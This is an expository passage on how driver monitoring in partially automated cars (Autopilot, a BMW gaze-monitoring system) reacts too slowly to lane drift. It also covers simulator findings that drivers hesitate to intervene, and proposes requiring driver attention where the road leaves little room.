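Checks on the driver reduce the problem, but they are slow compared with a drift out of the lane. On the road at Mountain View, Autopilot would first prompt the driver to hold the wheel after three minutes without detecting hands on it. The NTSB considers steering wheel pressure a poor measure of engagement because a driver can apply it without watching the road. The BMW in the study by Witt and colleagues monitored the driver's gaze instead, giving a first warning after three to five seconds of looking away and an urgent one four seconds later. A car with the 1-degree heading error can leave its lane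 before the first gaze warning.

Some drivers see the problem and still do nothing. *Take the Wheel* (Mok, Johns and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulator study in which a car repeatedly weaved within its lane without warning. Nine drivers intervened when they could correct the car by briefly holding the wheel, after which the automation resumed. Only five intervened when they had to switch the automation off, and four of those tried to nudge the wheel first. The car never left its lane, so tolerating the weaving was not necessarily a mistake. But a slow drift out of the lane looks much the same at first, and a driver who hesitates loses some of the little time available to correct it.

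After the BMW test, some drivers said the system would always warn them early if they had to intervene, although they had just experienced a drift without a warning. They had all reacted quickly during the test, but over months of uneventful driving, such a belief could well make a person less watchful.

Robot-gated systems deliberately lead people to expect a request when help is needed. The drivers in most of these experiments were supposed to be supervising, and many still reacted too late. Someone who relies on requests may not be looking at the road at all, in which case nobody can correct a low-uncertainty failure near the edge. One compromise is to require the person to watch wherever the car has little room, such as in narrow lanes, at exits and beside barriers, even if the uncertainty estimate is low. Many of these places can be identified in advance from a map, but a drift towards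 the edge of an ordinary straight road cannot.
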